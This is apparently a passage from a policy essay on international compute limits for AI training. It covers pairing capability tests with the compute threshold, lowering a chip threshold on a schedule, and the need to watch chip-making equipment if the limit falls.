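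Adding a capability test to the compute limit could catch a small model that proved dangerous. Developers would lose some certainty, because they could obey the limit and still fail the test after paying for the training. Inspectors couldn't test a model trained in secret, but they could use results from declared models to correct the chip threshold. If a declared model trained with 10^24 FLOP tested as capable as older models trained with 10^25, the technical body would have direct evidence for lowering the compute limit. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for their own experiments on efficiency, since good evidence at the largest scales is too expensive for most researchers to collect.

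The most practical chip agreement would probably lower its threshold automatically at a modest rate and let a technical body change that rate after giving notice. Developers could then plan for it to fall on schedule normally, and governments wouldn't have to renegotiate the agreement every time someone published a better algorithm.

A lower limit could also require inspectors to track chip-making equipment as well as finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think no secret factory could currently make advanced AI chips, because the process is too large and complex. But if much less computing were enough for a violation, a hidden factory making simpler chips might become feasible.
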